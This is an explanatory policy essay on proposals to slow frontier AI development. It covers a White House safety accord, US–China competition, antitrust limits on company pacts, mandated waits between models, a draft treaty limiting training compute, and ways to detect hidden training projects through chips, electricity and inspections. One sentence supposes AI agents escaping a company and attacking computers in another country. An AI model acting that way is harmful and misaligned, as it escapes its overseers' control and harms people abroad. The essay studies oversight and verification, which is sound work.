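The Trump administration has asked companies to make themselves safer without asking them to slow down. On 29 September the President and the heads of leading technology companies signed an accord at the White House. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Each company promised to monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside evaluator and put a committee of independent directors in charge of oversight. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed, according to Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*. The signatories accepted that Congress might later turn these promises into law.

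The administration's main reason for opposing a slowdown is China. In May 2025 the columnist Ross Douthat asked Vice President JD Vance whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he did not know, because China might carry on and Americans might end up living under Chinese AI. He was describing the assurance game, and his answer leaves room for a pause that China joined. The government has also delayed or blocked some American models on security grounds, so it evidently objects more to slowing the whole industry than to stopping one dangerous release.

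Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, objects to the idea of slowing down. At a Paris conference in June 2025 he said he disagreed with almost everything Amodei says about AI, and argued that developers make technology safe by working in the open, as medical researchers do. In January 2026 he added that predictions of doom scare people away from investments that would make AI safer. He has a point about products whose faults engineers can find and fix in use, but people who fear superintelligence reject the assumption that its faults could be handled this way. Nvidia would also lose sales if its customers trained fewer large models. When Huang testified to Congress late in 2026, he mostly said he did not know or recall things, according to reports relayed by thezvi in *AI #197*.

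Whether the fear of losing to China is justified depends on how much Chinese developers gain by following American ones. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are 6 to 7 months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow closely. Besides distillation, they gain by copying proven ways to save computing power and buying similar training tasks more cheaply.

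If a slowdown set American companies back six months and Chinese developers kept their present speed, the Chinese developers would almost catch up. But they would have fewer new American models to learn from, so they would probably slow down too. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on American companies' computing power or automated research would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. If American companies instead kept building and only delayed releasing their models, China might fall further behind. The United States could then regulate without waiting for a treaty.

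This is a good reply to the claim that any American slowdown would let China win. It is more convincing for a delay of months than for one of several years, which would give Chinese developers time to learn to lead. It is also consistent with Anthropic's view that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power and mainly need to avoid squandering it, since a country with a secure lead can give up some of it to work on safety.

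Other opponents suspect that the leading companies want a slowdown to protect their position. Trent says the word "frontier" "functions like a moat". Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, objects instead that pacing is too weak. He and Bernie Sanders want to ban AI that people cannot control.

### Competition law and enforcement

If competing companies privately agreed to delay better products, customers could accuse them of a conspiracy. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and good intentions are a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding because, it argued, low prices would lead to dangerous buildings. Earlier, in 1969, American carmakers settled a Justice Department lawsuit that accused them of agreeing to delay devices that reduce pollution. That delay harmed the public, which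 shows why the law discourages companies from slowing a technology together.

*Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes concern inside AI companies that safety work with competitors would attract regulators' attention, and notes that Anthropic has asked for official guidance on what is allowed. By November 2026 lawyers were publishing advice such as Seul, Kully and Serafino's *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (2026).

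Competition law is a serious obstacle to a private deal between developers to slow down, but a minor one for a government that wants a slowdown. Each company may still decide on its own to slow down, and companies may lobby together for a law. Kaplan describes Pachocki's limits as something each company would adopt individually, which is safer than a pact, though competitors who publicly invite one another to hold back can still face questions. If Congress ordered every developer to wait, complying would not be a conspiracy, and the Defense Production Act already gives companies a defence when they follow a voluntary agreement that the government has approved.

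Someone must also be able to punish a developer that breaks the rules. The White House accord is only "morally binding". In his November essay, Amodei asked Congress to make every frontier developer wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successor, and to let regulators extend the wait, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

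An advantage of a fixed wait between models is that it has more effect as AI speeds up. If building a successor takes nine months, a three-month wait stretches the cycle to a year and cuts the pace by a quarter. If AI could do the job in one month, the same wait would cut the pace by three quarters. This assumes that the developer does nothing useful towards the next model while it waits. To enforce that, a regulator would have to distinguish capability research from safety research, which is often hard. Regulators could at least inspect and fine a domestic company, but not a foreign project that they did not know existed.

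### Finding a hidden project

*Pacing the Frontier*'s signatories wanted tools for this problem, and the most detailed proposal is MIRI's November 2025 draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. MIRI's *Summary* presents it as an example of what governments could sign. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10^24 operations and monitored those above 10^22. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s (a leading Nvidia chip of 2023) would have to be in a declared, monitored building. Members would also ban research aimed at superintelligence, but people could keep using today's safe applications.

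Simple arithmetic shows which projects would be easy to find. An H100 running at about 40% of its peak speed performs roughly 4 × 10^14 operations a second and uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment.

| Size of training run | H100s needed to finish in a month | Electricity |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 operations | About 1,000 | 1.4 megawatts |
| 10^26 operations | About 100,000 | 140 megawatts |

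The larger project would use as much power as more than 100,000 American homes, while the smaller one could fit in an ordinary factory. Sixteen H100s would take about five years to perform 10^24 operations, which is why MIRI would leave groups that small alone. Newer chips need less electricity for the same work, so both projects are becoming easier to hide.

Inspectors would probably start with the supply of chips. One company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, using machines that only ASML in the Netherlands can supply. Governments could record each new chip at the factory and check later that it was where its owner claimed. Chips already sold are harder to trace. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought about 140,000 advanced chips into China in 2024, though the number could have been as low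 as 10,000 or as high as several hundred thousand. About 140,000 chips would be enough for the larger project.

Analysts can look for secret data centres by the electricity they use and the heat they give off. A big data centre needs substations, power lines or its own generators, and rows of cooling equipment that satellites can photograph. Epoch AI already uses such pictures, along with building permits, to estimate how much power known data centres can use. A government could hide a data centre underground or beside a steelworks, which also uses a lot of power, but it would still have to get rid of the heat. Satellites would be of little help in finding as few as a thousand chips.

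Inspectors need to know what the chips at declared sites are doing. The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that chips should occasionally save a record of the model they are training. The developer would keep a log of the whole training run, and inspectors would rerun parts of the training to check that the log matched the saved records. They would need to check only a sample of the chips. If a developer diverted 1% of its chips to secret work, inspectors who examined 300 at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one diverted chip.

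None of this reveals undeclared sites, as nuclear inspectors learned in Iraq. Before 1991 they regularly visited a declared site while a secret weapons programme went on in buildings they did not inspect. MIRI's draft therefore includes short-notice inspections of suspicious sites and protection for whistleblowers. Employees can reveal what cameras do not record, but the Soviet biological weapons programme ran for more than 15 years before defectors exposed it, and a project that uses AI in place of researchers has fewer people who might talk.

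The nuclear record gives a rough idea of how long detection might take:

- Iraq's enrichment programme: about nine years, from the early 1980s until inspectors uncovered it after the 1991 Gulf War
- Syria's reactor at Al Kibar: about six years, until 2007
- Iran's enrichment plant at Fordow: about three years before Western leaders revealed it in 2009, though their spies had found it earlier
- Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz: about two years, until an opposition group exposed it in 2002.

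Those discoveries came in time because none of the projects had yet produced a bomb. An AI project could move much faster. In 2024 xAI took 122 days to build a data centre with 100,000 chips, and a training run might last a few months. If detection took as long as it did in Iran, a hidden developer could finish several models before being discovered.

Governments would use all these methods at once, however, which improves the odds. Suppose, for illustration, that five independent methods each have a 20% chance of finding a project in a year. The chance that at least one succeeds is 43% after six months, 67% (1 − 0.8^5) after a year and 89% after two years. In practice the methods would not be fully independent, because a government able to deceive satellites would also watch its staff. Mauricio Baker and colleagues at RAND suggested in 2025 that states could eventually rely on six largely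 separate layers of checks, from security features built into chips to interviews and whistleblower programmes, though much of the equipment does not exist yet.

A secret project of frontier size therefore looks risky for any state that expects to need a year or more, while a short or small one might well succeed. The danger from a small project depends on progress in algorithms. MIRI believes its treaty would have been technically sufficient when written, but warns that better methods of building AI could make it less effective. Each improvement lets a hidden developer do more with the same thousand chips, so delaying agreement on limits also makes them harder to verify.

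Governments that discovered a violation would still have to decide how to respond. The MIRI draft would allow members to seize chips, sabotage a project or destroy its hardware by military force. The two countries whose agreement matters most are nuclear powers and are unlikely to threaten each other with such measures lightly, so the threat is more credible against a small state or a company.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

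The United States and China have begun to talk about AI but have not agreed to slow it down. After a summit in September 2026, the US government announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for the two countries to warn each other about AI incidents, Axios reported that month. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke writes in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

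The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, went further, saying the leaders had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported in November that no written statement from the talks contained this. The governments had been more precise two years earlier, when President Biden and Xi both affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the White House's record of their meeting.

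The two governments have put in writing only a general principle and a promise to keep talking. Neither has accepted a limit on training or offered to let the other inspect a data centre. The incident channel could still be valuable if AI agents escape from a company in one country and attack computers in the other, because a quick explanation might prevent the victim from treating the attack as deliberate.

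Some critics want more countries involved. The Toda Peace Institute argues that a coalition of democracies cannot manage a danger as large as the one Amodei describes, and wants the UN General Assembly to start work on verification before the next major leap in capability. A wider process would have more legitimacy, but it would help little unless the two countries with most of the leading developers took part.

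### What has been done, and what would count as progress

By early December 2026 most of the restraint had come from single companies acting alone:

| | Done | Only proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Slowing development | OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September. Anthropic moved pretraining of its next model from November to January | Slower progress across the industry |
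| Waiting before a new model helps build the next | Anthropic is testing a 14-day wait | 60 to 90 days, required by law |
| A common limit on capability | OpenAI and Anthropic have published their pretraining scores | The limit itself |
| Outside checks | Some evaluators work inside Anthropic and OpenAI on negotiated terms | The same access at every frontier company, required by law |
| US–China agreement | A dialogue and an incident channel announced | Verified limits on training |

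Anthropic's delay involves real changes. Mynavi News reports that the company has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, is moving more than 100 others, and will wait longer if its safeguards are not ready in January. But small-scale research continues, and outsiders have little means of checking the rest. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that nobody outside the company had seen the original November date and that Anthropic alone decides when the work is finished. The blog accepts that something was postponed, because Anthropic's prospectus mentioned a delay of more than a month and a false statement there would carry legal risk. METR's measurements stopped in late October, too early to show whether the delay slowed anything.

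METR could repeat its study in the spring of 2027. If it found that Anthropic's rate of improvement had fallen while its rivals' had not risen, that would be the first good evidence that a leading company can slow down without being replaced. It would be a stronger sign if a company published a limit and evaluators confirmed that it stopped there before all its competitors had reached the same point. Comparable scores from a Chinese developer would help even more, since almost all the current proposals come from Americans.

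Governments could test how well hidden AI projects can be detected instead of guessing. The United States could hide 10,000 chips on its own territory and ask a separate team to find them using only the information a foreign power would have. Repeating this with different amounts of hardware and hiding places would show how small a project must be to usually escape notice. China could do the same, and the two countries could compare results without revealing anything about their models.

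The United States and China could start with limits that are easier to verify. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union could not agree on how many inspections a complete ban on nuclear tests would need. They instead banned tests in the air, in space and under water, which each side could detect on its own, and left underground tests for later. A similar first agreement on AI might cover only the largest data centres, with each country admitting the other's inspectors to one site as a trial. If the two countries could not manage even that, a promise to limit superintelligence would be worth very little.
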